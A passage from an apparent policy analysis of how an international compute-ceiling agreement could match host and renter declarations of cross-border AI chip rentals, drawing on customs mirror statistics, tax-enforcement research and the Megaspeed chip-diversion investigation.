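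The states could instead divide the hours by ownership, so that B and D each add 21.8 million. These amounts would add up correctly, but the accounts would change whenever an investor sold its stake, even if the chips kept doing the same work for the same people. A pension fund with 10 percent of the shares would also add a tenth of the compute to its state's account, although the fund couldn't run any programs on the chips.

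A simpler rule would assign all of a joint venture's compute to its ultimate parent's state if one parent controls it, and to the state of its own headquarters if none does. Indosat's ownership shows why the states would need to define control. According to Fortune (2026), the Qatari telecom group Ooredoo bought 65 percent of Indosat in 2008, and a $6 billion merger in 2022 combined it with a unit of the Hong Kong group Hutchison. These owners don't affect how INF Tech's rental is counted, because Indosat is the provider and its chips are in Indonesia. But if Indosat rented chips in Malaysia for its own use, the states would have to decide whether to assign that compute to Indonesia, Qatar or Hong Kong.

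### A company's own data center abroad

Suppose a company in B builds a data center in A, installs 10,000 H100s and uses all of them for its own research. The chips can supply 21.8 million chip-hours a quarter. There is no customer, contract or invoice, so a system based on rentals records nothing and the hours stay in A's account. If B declares all the compute its companies use abroad, it adds 21.8 million chip-hours that A hasn't subtracted.

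The result also depends on how the company is organized. If it puts the data center in a subsidiary that charges the parent for using the chips, there is an invoice, and both states can record a rental. If the parent owns the chips directly, there may be no invoice. This difference moves 21.8 million chip-hours from one state's account to another's without any physical change.

The agreement could treat a company's use of its own chips abroad as a rental. A would declare the hours as an outflow to B, and B would declare them as an inflow from A. With no invoice, both would rely on the company's record of which chips were assigned to which jobs. This is weak evidence, because one company supplies both figures. But A knows how many chips are in the building, so it would have reason to question B's figure if it exceeded the hours those chips could supply.

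Only the chip-hours that the company uses itself should move to B's account. If it rents 6,000 of the 10,000 chips to customers in A, uses 3,000 for research and keeps 1,000 spare, B should add 6.6 million chip-hours for the 3,000. The other 15.3 million stay with A. Assigning chip-hours by ownership would put all 21.8 million in B's account, including those the company had sold to customers in A.

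### Three ways to stop the double counting

The host could identify the final user of every chip and declare the rental as one to that user's state, skipping the companies in between. This is the most direct answer, and some of the information it needs may soon exist. *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, warns that data centers may need to know what their customers' customers are doing. PRIA's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* reports that a separate US rule of January 2026 on chip exports to China requires exporters to give the government lists of intended remote users. But these lists don't show who rented the chips later.

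The term "final user" also needs a careful definition, because Tencent is a cloud provider too. If it rents some of the Osaka chips to a German carmaker that runs its own programs on them, the carmaker is the final user. Tencent remains the final user if the carmaker only sends questions to a model that Tencent runs. Without this distinction, the states would have to trace every question anyone asks a chatbot.

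If the intermediary's state does the netting, no one needs to know the whole chain. Each company declares only the contracts it has signed, and C subtracts what its companies rent out from what they rent in. C can collect both figures on one form, since the same company buys and sells the chip-hours. But netting only works if C participates and keeps good records, and it is discouraging that so few countries report their re-exports. Small errors also matter more in a hub. If C's companies rent in 200 million chip-hours and rent them all out again, but fail to declare 5 percent of the outflow, C's net figure will include 10 million hours that its companies never used.

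The rental code on the suggested declaration form could also identify the whole chain of contracts. C's company would have to include the provider's code for the 20,000 chips in its contract with B's company, so the states could see when two declarations cover the same hours. If C's company rented 12,000 chips to B and 5,000 to D and kept 3,000, it would add a different ending to the code for each part. The parts would come to 26.2, 10.9 and 6.6 million chip-hours, and their total couldn't exceed the 43.7 million under the original code.

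No state is known to require such a code, but companies may soon have a reason to change the contracts that would include it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer suggests that the US rule may require amendments to data centers' contracts with their customers, and to those customers' contracts with their own customers. A code need not reveal anyone's name to the public, which matters when a customer insists on confidentiality, as Datasection's does. It would be harder to use if an intermediary pooled chips from several states and moved customers between them, because the intermediary would have to record how many hours each customer received under each code.

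Combining the identifier with netting would probably work best. Companies would declare every contract they sign, and the identifier would show which contracts belong to the same chain. If C stayed outside the agreement, netting alone would leave A with an unmatched outflow to C and B with an unmatched inflow from C. With the identifier on both entries, A and B could see that they cover the same 43.7 million chip-hours and attribute them to B without C's help.

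## What can a gap reveal about double counting, omission or concealment?

Two parties' records can differ by tens of percent even when both report honestly, so the size of a gap is weak evidence of cheating. Customs officers still find fraud by comparing mirror records and checking which entries have no match and what goods they cover. Economists have also tested whether gaps are larger where cheating is more profitable. Both methods could be used for compute, although the economists' test would be harder to apply.

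### Matching one entry at a time

In the customs method that Geourjon and colleagues describe in their IMF manual, officers remove freight and insurance from the values in their own country's import declarations. They add up the entries for each combination of six-digit product code and country of dispatch. Then they convert the partner countries' export figures into the same currency and put both sets in one file. A combination that appears on both sides is a matching flow. The rest are unmatched entries, which are either lost exports or orphan imports.

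Officers usually start with a whole chapter of the tariff, such as cotton, and work down to the products that cause the gap. More detail produces more unmatched entries. In the manual's hypothetical data, 93 percent of chapters match, but only 65 percent of individual products do. The share falls to 36 percent when officers also separate the data by partner country.

Comparing two measures of the same goods can show what kind of error occurred. For one product code in the hypothetical data, the importing country records 1.47 times the weight that exporters record but only 0.38 times the value. The goods evidently arrived, so the price was probably understated. For sugar, the importing country records about a tenth or less of the exporters' weight and value, which suggests that most of the sugar is missing from the import records.

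For compute, the finest level is one rental of one chip model at one data center in one quarter. A rental is a matched entry if both states' forms carry the same rental code, and a host-only or renter-only entry otherwise. The number of chips and the number of chip-hours can stand in for weight and value. Suppose a host declares 10,000 chips and 21.8 million chip-hours, while the renting state declares 13.1 million chip-hours, leaving a gap of 8.7 million. If the renting state also declares 10,000 chips, the two states agree on the number of chips and probably define an hour differently. If it declares 6,000 chips, it has left out 4,000.

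### How two large errors can leave a zero total

An importer can evade tax without changing the total value of recorded imports. Suppose a trader brings in $10 million of goods taxed at 60 percent and declares them as similar goods taxed at 10 percent. The exporting country records $10 million under the correct product code, and the importing country records $10 million under the wrong one. The total for the chapter that contains both codes shows no gap, but the importing country's government has lost $5 million in tax.

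The same thing can happen between host state A and renting state B. The figures in this invented example are in millions of chip-hours.

| Rental | A declares | B declares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 2 | 40 | 0 | +40 |
| 3 | 0 | 40 | −40 |
| Total | 70 | 70 | 0 |

Rentals 2 and 3 may be the same rental with a mistyped code, in which case the total of 70 million and both national compute accounts are correct. Otherwise, they are separate rentals and each state omitted one. Then the true total is 110 million, A's account is 40 million too high and B's is 40 million too low. The chip model, data center and dates on the two forms would usually show which explanation is right.

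An analyst could try to catch such cases by adding the absolute values of the gaps, which gives 80 million here, but this total counts one mistake twice if the cause is a mistyped code. Nitsch (2017), in *Trade Misinvoicing in Developing Countries*, gives the same warning about misclassified goods.

Declaring a less powerful chip would be the closest equivalent of choosing a lower-taxed product code. If B's customers rent 10,000 B200s for a quarter and B declares them as H100s, both states report 21.8 million chip-hours. Weighted by TPP, the B200s supply the equivalent of 49.7 million H100-hours, so B's account is 27.8 million H100-hours too low. Separate lines for each chip model would reveal the mismatch.

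### What might each pattern mean?

A grid in the IMF manual lists possible explanations for a zero, positive or negative gap. The table below does the same for compute. Its entries are suggestions, since nobody has pairs of host and renter declarations to test them on.

| Pattern | Innocent explanation | Suspicious explanation | Next record to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched entry, no gap | Both records are right | Both states rely on the same false invoice | Customer's own job log |
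| Matched entry, host's figure higher | The customer counted only working hours, or its invoices came late | The renting state understates the rental, or the host overstates it | Definitions and dates on both forms, then the job log |
| Matched entry, renter's figure higher | The customer counted parts of chips as whole chips, or ignored failures | The host understates a rental that it should not have allowed | Provider's assignment and repair records |
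| Host-only entry | The rental was below the renting state's minimum, or the host named the wrong partner | The renting state conceals the rental, or the host invented it | Contract, payments and chip activity |
| Renter-only entry | The provider named an intermediary in another state as its customer | The host conceals a forbidden customer, or the renting state invents a rental to explain work done on secret chips at home | Provider's billing record |
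| Host-only and renter-only entries of equal size | Someone mistyped the rental code | Each state left out a different rental | Chip model, data center and dates |
| Equal hours, different chip models | The two forms use different names for one model | A state declares the wrong model to lower its account | Chip inventory and the customer's software records |
| Two renting states declare the same hours | The states attribute customers differently | An intermediary hides who uses the chips | Subleases and ownership records |

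Double counting is probably the easiest of these problems to confirm, because the shared rental code reveals it and the subleases should show which declaration is wrong. An omission leaves less evidence because the missing declaration can't be checked.

A positive gap also doesn't show which state is at fault. The renting state can lower its account by leaving out a rental, but the host can lower its account by inventing one. If A is close to its ceiling and declares an imaginary 20 million chip-hours rented to B, the entry looks exactly like a real rental that B has concealed. Telemetry from the data center might show that the chips were busy, but A's own companies could have been using them. B's companies would need to prove that they had no such contract, which is difficult. A customer's payment to the provider would be much better evidence that the rental took place.

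### Do gaps contain evidence of evasion?

In *Measuring Tariff Evasion and Smuggling*, Fisman (2009) credits Bhagwati's 1964 study with the idea that recorded exports and imports might differ because importers understate the value of their shipments to avoid tariffs. Many other things could also explain the difference, so the gap alone couldn't show that importers were evading tariffs.

Fisman and Wei (2003), in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, a paper that appeared in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2004, looked instead at whether gaps were wider for products with higher taxes. They compared Hong Kong's records of its own exports to China in 1998 with China's records of imports from Hong Kong, for 1,663 products. Their basic equation is

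log(X) − log(M) = α + βT + e

where, for each product,

- X is the value of exports that Hong Kong recorded;
- M is the value of imports that China recorded;
- T is China's tax rate, including both the tariff and value-added tax;
- α is a constant, β is the effect of the tax rate, and e is everything else that affects the gap.

If the gaps came only from clerical mistakes, β should be about zero, because clerks have no reason to make more mistakes with highly taxed products. Fisman and Wei estimated β at 2.93, with a standard error of 0.74, which means that each extra percentage point of tax went with a gap about 3 percent wider.

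An investigator who looked only at the average gap would have wrongly concluded that little was missing. The average was slightly negative, meaning that China tended to record more imports than Hong Kong recorded exports. Fisman and Wei think this happened because China counted some goods from other countries as coming from Hong Kong. Those goods faced the same tax wherever they came from, so the mistake shouldn't have been more common for highly taxed products.

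The test is much less useful for identifying individual cheats. Tax rates explained only about 2 percent of the variation in the gaps, so a wide gap for a highly taxed product could easily have an innocent explanation. The result is convincing because it holds across more than a thousand products.

Fisman and Wei also found that importers were relabeling goods. They compared each product with others in the same four-digit category, which are similar enough to be mistaken for each other. Among products taxed at the same rate, the gap was wider for those with lower-taxed similar products, as one would expect if importers declared highly taxed products under lower-taxed codes. The physical quantities also fit this explanation. Once Fisman and Wei allowed for relabeling, they found no evidence that importers were understating the total quantity.

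In 1996, for example, the average gap was 64 percent higher for the most heavily taxed products in a furniture category than for the least taxed. In 1997, China introduced uniform furniture taxes, so importers could no longer save tax by declaring one type of furniture as another, and the difference fell to about 3 percent.

### Smuggled antiques

In the antiques trade, the exporter, rather than the importer, has a reason to lie. Most countries restrict exports of cultural objects, but the United States charges no tariff on antiques and can seize them if the importer makes a false declaration. In *The Smuggling of Art, and the Art of Smuggling*, Fisman and Wei (2009) therefore treated American import records as more reliable and compared them with the export records of 162 countries between 1996 and 2005.

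Countries with higher corruption scores had wider gaps, with a correlation of 0.52 in 2000. The relationship was stronger for countries with objects among the highlights of New York's Metropolitan Museum of Art, which Fisman and Wei used to measure how many desirable antiques a country has. They found a similar relationship in the import records of Canada, Germany, Britain and Switzerland.

Corrupt countries might keep poor records, so Fisman and Wei repeated the test with toys. The United States also charges no tariff on toys, but exporters have no comparable restrictions to evade. The relationship with corruption disappeared. Poor record-keeping should affect toys as well as antiques, so this is a strong argument against it as the main explanation.

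The study has an important weakness for monitoring states over time. When Fisman and Wei compared each country only with itself in other years, the effect of corruption was no longer statistically significant. This is not surprising, because corruption scores change slowly, but it means the main result comes from differences between countries. Fisman and Wei also declined to estimate the total volume of smuggling. American import figures tend to exceed other countries' export figures for all kinds of goods, so a gap in antiques doesn't measure how many antiques smugglers moved.

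More recently, Acciai, Belloni and colleagues compared Italy's export records for cultural goods with its partners' import records from 1994 to 2023, and found that many objects appear only in the partners' records.

### The incentive to cheat on a compute ceiling

In a compute agreement, the equivalent of the tax rate is how much a state gains by not declaring a rental. Under national ceilings, the gain depends on how close the state is to its ceiling. A state at 60 percent of its ceiling has little reason to hide 5 million chip-hours, but a state at 99 percent may have a strong one.

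Suppose states B and E have no chips and rent all their compute from abroad. B's ceiling is 120 million chip-hours a quarter and E's is 200 million. The figures in this invented example are in millions, and each percentage is the gap divided by the mean of the two declarations.

| Quarter | Hosts declare for B | B declares | B's gap | Hosts declare for E | E declares | E's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
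| 1 | 80 | 76 | +4 (5%) | 80 | 64 | +16 (22%) |
| 2 | 100 | 95 | +5 (5%) | 100 | 80 | +20 (22%) |
| 3 | 120 | 112 | +8 (7%) | 120 | 96 | +24 (22%) |
| 4 | 140 | 118 | +22 (17%) | 140 | 112 | +28 (22%) |

E's gap is larger in every quarter, but B's is a stronger reason to investigate. E always declares 80 percent of the hosts' figure, which could easily come from a different definition of an hour. B's gap widens sharply when the hosts' figures rise above B's ceiling, and B's own declaration stops just below that ceiling. This doesn't prove that B is cheating, because its companies might have switched to a new provider that quarter and reported late.

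Measuring how close a state is to its ceiling is difficult. If the analyst uses B's own declarations, any rentals B hides will make it look further from the ceiling than it is. If the analyst uses the hosts' figures, a host that accidentally counts a rental twice will increase both the gap and B's apparent use, so the two would rise together even if B were honest.

A scheduled change in the ceiling would give a cleaner test, because counting mistakes can't affect the schedule. Suppose the agreement lowers B's ceiling by 20 percent but leaves other states' ceilings alone. If only B's gaps then widen, cheating becomes a more likely explanation. The analyst could also look at chips that don't count toward the ceiling, as Fisman and Wei did with toys. If B's gaps widen for those chips too, poor record-keeping is more likely.

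The test works best if one of the two parties reports honestly. In the Hong Kong study, the exporters had little to gain from lying to Hong Kong's customs officers about goods that China would tax. A host near its own ceiling has something to gain from inventing rentals, so its declarations would be a poor benchmark. Analysts should start with pairs in which the renting state is near its ceiling and the host is well below its own.

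There may also be too few declarations to distinguish an effect from noise. With 100 products instead of 1,663 and the same amount of noise, the standard error in the Hong Kong study would have been about 3, as large as the effect. An agreement with a few host states might take many years to produce enough quarterly totals. Comparing individual rentals would provide more data, but rentals by the same customer would often contain the same mistakes, so a thousand rentals would contain less information than a thousand unrelated products.

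Even a flat pattern wouldn't show that everyone was honest. Fisman points out that higher tariffs don't necessarily lead to more evasion, because evasion also depends on the penalty and on how much risk traders will take. If the fine is a multiple of the tax evaded, a cautious trader may become more honest as the tax rises. Similarly, a state near its ceiling might expect more inspections and declare more carefully. A state that always hides the same share of its rentals would show no change as it approached its ceiling.

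Cheats can also change methods. In *How helpful are mirror statistics for Customs reform?*, Grigoriou, Kalizinje and Raballand describe a study of 15 countries that joined the World Trade Organization between 1996 and 2008. After these countries joined, importers evaded less by understating values, but where tariffs had risen they understated quantities instead. Nitsch gives an example from the Philippines, where stricter inspection of shipments from some countries led importers to bring goods in through duty-exempt zones. If checks under a compute agreement covered only host-only entries, states would have a reason to declare the wrong chip or split rentals to stay below the minimum size.

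### What have customs administrations found?

Customs officers need evidence from outside their own records because importers know much more about the goods. In Gabon between 2013 and 2015, officers checked 90 percent of import declarations and found only 1.13 percent of those incorrect. Geourjon and colleagues think a lot of fraud went undetected or unreported, partly because some inspectors may cooperate with importers. An exporter's declaration is useful because the local inspector can't alter it.

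The IMF manual reports encouraging results from unnamed African customs administrations. One said that the unpaid duties and taxes its auditors detected after clearance doubled between 2020 and 2022, and that mirror analysis contributed significantly to the increase. Another said that 15 percent of the money it recovered after clearance came from audits that began with a mirror gap. A third found false or missing declarations for meat, wheat and cement.

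Grigoriou and colleagues report that in Cameroon, gaps shrank after customs officers tightened controls on some of the goods involved. Italy used mirror data to look for undervalued textiles from the Far East arriving at Naples, and the average declared import value of textiles and related products nearly quadrupled between 2003 and 2012. Grigoriou and colleagues also say that in the African countries where researchers applied the method, the main gaps came from fewer than ten products, often the ones officers already considered risky. That makes the method practical for an administration with few auditors.

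These results come mostly from administrations describing their own reforms, and they don't show what would have happened without the mirror data. Cameroon also changed how it monitored its customs staff, and part of the increase in Italy could reflect higher prices or better clothes. The 15 percent figure is more informative because it is based on money from audits that started with a gap. But the manual doesn't report how many other audits started that way and found nothing, so we can't calculate a false-alarm rate from it. The parties to a compute agreement would need that rate to estimate how often they would accuse honest states.

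### The dispute over illicit financial flows

Some researchers add up the mirror gaps for a whole country or region and treat the total as an estimate of the money that left illegally through false trade invoices. Global Financial Integrity, a research group, has published many such estimates. Its *Trade-Related Illicit Financial Flows in Developing Europe 2013–2022* (2026) finds that the region's annual trade gap almost doubled over the decade.

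Nitsch argues that totals of this kind can't support such conclusions. Traders misstate invoices for many reasons besides moving money abroad. In the 1980s, for example, Turkish exporters inflated their invoices to collect subsidies. Errors can also cancel out or be counted twice in the totals. Researchers tend to assume that one country's record is right, and some apply the gap found in trade with rich countries to all of a country's trade.

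Estimates of false invoicing vary so much that it is hard to know which to believe. One estimate for Turkey is $8.1 billion a year for 1990 to 2007, while another is $50 billion a year for 2004 to 2013. The different periods seem unlikely to explain a sixfold difference. Nitsch concludes that accepting these estimates is largely a matter of faith. In another paper, *Trillion Dollar Estimate*, Nitsch criticizes the widely quoted claim that developing countries lose about $1 trillion a year to illicit flows, because it rests on arbitrary assumptions and skewed samples.

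A very large gap can arise without concealment, as Zambia's copper exports show. Between 2008 and 2011, Zambia recorded more than half its exports as going to Switzerland. Switzerland's figure for imports from Zambia was about 6,000 times smaller. The mining companies had their headquarters in Switzerland, but the copper went elsewhere. A host state could create the same kind of gap by attributing rentals to the country where the customer has its headquarters, if that country counted only chips that its own residents used.

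Global Financial Integrity cut its estimate for India by 85 percent in its 2017 report, according to the Center for Global Development, which published Nitsch's 2017 paper. The group had found that official statistics did record large gold exports to Switzerland that it had previously counted as falsely invoiced.

Defenders of mirror data can answer some of these objections. Global Financial Integrity now describes a method that calculates lost tariffs from six-digit product data for each partner country, which avoids some of the problems with totals. Its sources include Hong Kong's statistics, which can help separate re-exports from other trade. *Measuring illicit financial flows* (2022) estimates freight and insurance costs for individual products and presents its results as upper bounds on false invoicing. An upper bound is easier to defend than a single estimate, although it may be far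 above the true figure.

The defenders' best argument is that gaps aren't random. Grigoriou and colleagues cite a study in which tariffs and other national characteristics correctly predicted up to 68 percent of orphan imports. Together with the Hong Kong and antiques studies, this makes it hard to dismiss mirror gaps as statistical noise. But it doesn't answer Nitsch's main objection, because a gap can vary with the incentive to cheat even if most of its size has an innocent cause. In *Trade estimates*, the Tax Justice Network, which campaigns against tax abuse, sensibly advises against using this type of estimate to measure the scale of illicit flows, but says it may be suitable for choosing what to audit.

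Analysts could easily make the same mistake with compute. An analyst who treated every positive gap as concealed compute would accuse B of hiding 40 million chip-hours in the earlier example, where A declared reserved hours and B declared working hours. Adding up such gaps across dozens of states would produce an alarming but nearly meaningless total.

Geourjon and colleagues give customs officers a stricter rule. A gap is a reason to look for an explanation, and officers should suspect fraud only after examining the likely causes. Before concluding that fraud occurred, they must complete a formal check under customs law, which generally doesn't admit a statistical discrepancy as evidence.

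Officers can't check every gap, so the manual tells them to look for gaps linked to other warning signs, such as an importer with a record of fraud or goods from a country that is unlikely to produce them. It also advises them to take small gaps seriously if they recur over time or across importers. For compute, a gap of 2 million chip-hours that appears every quarter at the same provider might deserve attention before a single gap of 20 million that followed a change of billing system.

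## When would both states fail to declare a rental?

If neither state declares a rental, their figures match at zero and the comparison misses it. How often this would happen depends mainly on what each state gains or loses by declaring. When an agreement counts rented compute toward the renting state's ceiling, a host near its own ceiling has a reason to declare its rentals, and a renting state near its ceiling has a reason to leave them out.

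### Opposed interests

In the earlier example, customers in state B rent 45,800 chips from state A, or about 100 million chip-hours a quarter. Suppose both states are at their ceilings. The table shows, in millions of chip-hours, how much room each state gains or loses under its ceiling.

| | B declares | B omits |
|---|---|---|
| A declares | A +100, B −100, no gap | A +100, B 0, gap of +100 |
| A omits | A 0, B −100, gap of −100 | A 0, B 0, no gap |

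A does better by declaring the rental, whatever B does, while B does better by omitting it unless a gap between their declarations has consequences. Suppose an inquiry into a gap has a 50 percent chance of proving B's omission, and the agreement then cuts B's ceiling by 250 million chip-hours. B expects to lose 125 million chip-hours by omitting the rental and 100 million by declaring it, so it declares. This depends on A declaring too, because if A did not declare the rental, there would be no gap to investigate and B would lose nothing by omitting it.

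A state may also misstate the size of a rental. If the true figure is 100 million chip-hours, A gains by declaring 120 million and B gains by declaring 80 million. When both states are near their ceilings, the true figure therefore probably lies between their declarations. Trade statisticians can't normally assume this, because most of the gaps they see come from differences in methods and sources. If A and B declare the same amount despite their opposing interests, the match is fairly good evidence that the amount is right, provided that B hasn't copied it from the provider's invoice.

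### When the host has no reason to declare

The comparison gets much weaker when the host is well below its ceiling. Suppose A's ceiling is 400 million chip-hours and its chips supply only 218.4 million. A then stays under the ceiling even if it declares no rentals. Declaring takes some work, and A's data centers may have promised their customers confidentiality, so even a small burden could be enough to keep A from declaring.

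Host states also have commercial reasons to protect foreign customers. Tan reports that much of the new data center capacity in Southeast Asia will serve Chinese customers who have reserved it for five to seven years, and expects that host countries would lose revenue and relationships if remote access were restricted.

B could also pay A to stay silent. If an extra hour under the ceiling is worth $2 to B and 50 cents to A, silence about the rental is worth $200 million to B and costs A $50 million. Any payment between those amounts benefits both states. If they value the hours equally, no payment benefits both, which is why two states at their ceilings would find it hard to agree on silence.

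The next table extends the comparison to other situations. The results are predictions based on the incentives, because no state has yet had to make such a declaration.

| Situation | Does the host gain by declaring? | Does the renting state gain by omitting? | Probable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are near their ceilings | Yes | Yes, unless it fears an inquiry | Both declare, or only the host does |
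| The host has spare room | No | Yes | Neither declares |
| The renting state pays for silence | Yes, but the payment is worth more | Yes | Neither declares |
| The states are allies and the host has spare room | No | Yes | Neither declares |
| The renting state doesn't know about the contract | Yes | It makes no choice | Only the host declares |
| The host is outside the agreement | It has no account | Yes | Neither declares |
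| The renting state is outside the agreement | Only if the host may still subtract the rental | It has no account | Only the host declares, or neither does |
| Another law forbids the rental | No, if the host or its companies could face penalties | Yes | Neither declares |

If A and B are allies, B doesn't need to pay A to leave the rental undeclared, because A may be glad to help. But if A is also at its ceiling, leaving the rental undeclared doesn't help the two states together, since A loses exactly as much room as B gains.

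If two members both fail to declare a rental, the compute stays in A's account, as if A had secretly lent B part of its unused allowance. That may be tolerable if the agreement is meant only to limit the world's total compute, but if it is meant to keep B below a certain level, the omission is as serious as any other concealed rental.

When the host is outside the agreement, no account includes its chips. If B then omits the rental, the accounts leave out 100 million chip-hours, and no partner has a record that contradicts B's. B's companies would have a strong reason to switch to such hosts.

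A renting state outside the agreement is a different problem. One remedy suggested earlier was to let a host subtract only the compute it rents to states that also declare. This would keep compute rented to outside states in the accounts, but it would remove the host's reason to report customers there.

Normally, only the renter's state is unaware of a rental, and it learns of the contract from the host-only entry. But both states can be unaware. In the Osaka case, Japan might know only about the Japanese intermediary. If China also didn't ask Tencent about its foreign rentals, both governments would omit the rental without lying.

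The last row of the table matters most now. Under the November 2026 US rule on remote access, a data center that serves Chinese companies without the required license risks losing its supply of chips. The provider, the customer and possibly both governments then share an interest in not declaring the rental. A compute agreement that charged for rentals would conflict with a law that punished them, because the host would have to reveal the rentals to get its allowance back.

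### What tax authorities have learned from paired reports

Tax authorities have long compared two parties' reports of the same payment. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, studied more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half of them. Taxpayers understated their income by about 0.3 percent when an employer, bank or other third party had also reported it, and by roughly 40 percent when no one else had.

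The following year, the tax authority sent letters threatening an audit to some of the taxpayers, again chosen at random. The letters raised the income that only the taxpayer reported but had no effect on income that third parties also reported. This suggests most people were already honest where someone else's report could contradict them. The comparison between types of income is less certain than the effect of the letters, because nobody assigned the types at random. People who want to hide income may choose self-employment, and auditors miss some cash payments.

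Value-added tax is closer to the compute account. The seller owes tax on a sale, and a business that buys can deduct the tax it paid. The seller therefore gains by hiding the sale and the buyer gains by declaring it, just as a renting state gains by omitting a rental and a host gains by declaring it.

Pomeranz (2015), in *No Taxation without Information*, tested this with more than 400,000 firms in Chile. The tax authority sent a letter warning of closer monitoring to over 100,000 of them, chosen at random. The warning had less effect on reported sales between firms, which leave records on both sides, than on sales to consumers. In a second experiment, the authority told a random selection of firms it suspected of evasion that it was about to audit them. Their suppliers then paid more tax but their customers didn't, as one would expect if an audited firm's deductions reveal its suppliers'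 sales.

Value-added tax is hardest to enforce on sales to consumers, who can't deduct the tax and so have little reason to insist on a receipt. A host with plenty of spare room likewise has little reason to insist on a record of the rental.

When a comparison exposes a discrepancy, the reporting party can correct one figure and offset the correction with another. In *Dodging the Taxman*, Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017) studied firms in Ecuador that the tax authority had notified because their reported revenue was lower than other records implied. Many filed corrected returns, and when the notice gave a revenue figure, they matched it. But for every extra dollar of revenue, they also reported 96 cents of extra costs, which were harder to check, so the government collected little additional tax.

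A state could also offset declared rentals by reporting less compute of its own. Suppose B must add 40 million chip-hours of rentals to its account because hosts declared them. If B then reports that broken chips have reduced its installed compute by 38.4 million chip-hours, its account rises by only 1.6 million. This could easily happen under an agreement that verified rentals carefully but relied on each state's unverified count of its own chips.

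The tax studies probably apply better to companies than to states. A government could require both a cloud provider and its customer to report, and it can demand their records and fine them. In Denmark, Chile and Ecuador, a single authority received both sides' reports, but no government can demand records from both A and B or fine them both. States can also decide what their companies must report, or order them to keep a contract secret.

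A rental is also harder to hide when more people know about it. Kleven, Kreiner and Saez (2016) argue in *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?* that a large firm can't easily agree with its employees to cheat on taxes, because any one of them could reveal it. A large rental likewise involves many engineers, accountants and bankers, so companies may not be able to keep it secret for long. Two governments may have more success if their officials control who sees the records and can punish anyone who talks.

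### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, shows how hard it can be to find out where chips are and who uses them. The US Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024 for possible export violations, according to the US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. Also in June, US agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed on site and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department now leads the criminal investigation. Its statement of 17 November 2026 announced no charges against Megaspeed, and The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas* notes that such investigations can end without charges.

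Malaysia and Singapore have confirmed part of the shipments' route. CNA's *Malaysia says probing Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* reports that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, is a tenant at data centers in Malaysia and does not need a permit to import AI chips. Since July 2025, however, sending high-performance US chips out of Malaysia has required a permit. Singapore's home affairs ministry said that companies under investigation had bought servers and sent them through Singapore to Malaysia. Singapore's police are investigating whether the servers then went elsewhere, contrary to what the companies had declared.

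Megaspeed reportedly bought $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips between June 2024 and February 2026 (Malaysiakini, *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin*). Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported $787 million of Nvidia chips after Nvidia says it had cut the company off, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*. Bloomberg also reported a difference of about 50,000 chips between deliveries to Megaspeed and what Nvidia told the US authorities, according to the Ukrainian outlet LB.ua (*Bloomberg*, 2026).

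Shilov, in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, summarizes a New York Times investigation into whether Megaspeed made chips available to Chinese companies and whether it shipped chips on to China. Chinese companies' use of chips in Malaysia would be a cross-border rental. Tan wrote in May 2026 that such rentals were legal under US law, although the Commerce Department now claims that an older rule already covered some of them. Shipping the chips to China without a US license would be smuggling, and there would be no rental to declare.

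Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In December 2025 it said that US officials, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had inspected its sites several times over the previous six months and found no evidence of illegal activity, according to The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed’s unit*. The Malaysian ministry replied in November 2026 that it "has never cleared" Megaspeed or Speedmatrix, and that visits to data centers were part of its regular monitoring. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that Malaysia's prime minister said there was no evidence that Megaspeed's hardware had left the country. It also describes Singapore's criminal charges over 917 servers, but they name other companies.

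### What would paired declarations have shown?

The answer depends on which account of the chips is true. The table assumes that Malaysia, Singapore and China all declare rentals, with Malaysia as host and Megaspeed as an intermediary in Singapore.

| Where the chips were and who used them | If every state reports accurately | If China omits the rental | If all three omit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| In Malaysia, used by Chinese companies | Matching entries from Malaysia to China through Singapore | An outflow to China with no match | Nothing |
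| In Malaysia, used by local companies | No rental between Malaysia and China | No rental to omit | No rental to omit |
| In China | No rental | No rental to omit | No rental to omit |

If the chips were in Malaysia and served Chinese customers, a host-only entry could have given investigators the customer's country, a site and a number of chips. A difference of 50,000 chips would be 109 million chip-hours a quarter if the chips ran continuously, which is too large to be a rounding error. But the reported difference may have another cause, such as chips bought through distributors or counted on different dates.

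The two governments would have had little reason to make those declarations. Malaysia had no national compute ceiling, so naming Chinese customers would not have allowed it to host more compute, and could have brought more pressure from Washington. China would have gained nothing by revealing where its companies found restricted chips. If ceilings had been in place, Malaysia could have had a reason to declare the rentals, but only if it was close to its own ceiling.

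If the chips went to China, comparing rentals would have been the wrong test, because both countries could truthfully declare none. The errors would be in their counts of installed chips, with Malaysia's too high and China's too low. A false claim that the chips were in Malaysia serving a foreign customer would be easier to catch, because the customer's government could say it knew of no such rental. If the supposed customer were local, there would be no second government to ask.

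### Finding the rental in other records

Records other than the two declarations can show chip use that neither state has explained. The next table applies this to the earlier example, in which state A has 100,000 chips, and assumes that neither A nor B declares the 45,800 that B's customers rent.

| Record | What it shows in the example | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Suppliers delivered 100,000 chips to A | A never had the chips |
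| Inventory and inspection | All 100,000 are still in A's data centers | The chips have left |
| Electricity use and telemetry | Nearly all of them are working | The missing customers' chips are idle |
| Local customers' contracts and job logs | A's companies use 54,200 chips | Local demand explains everything |
| Payments | A company in B pays the provider | The remaining user is in some other state |

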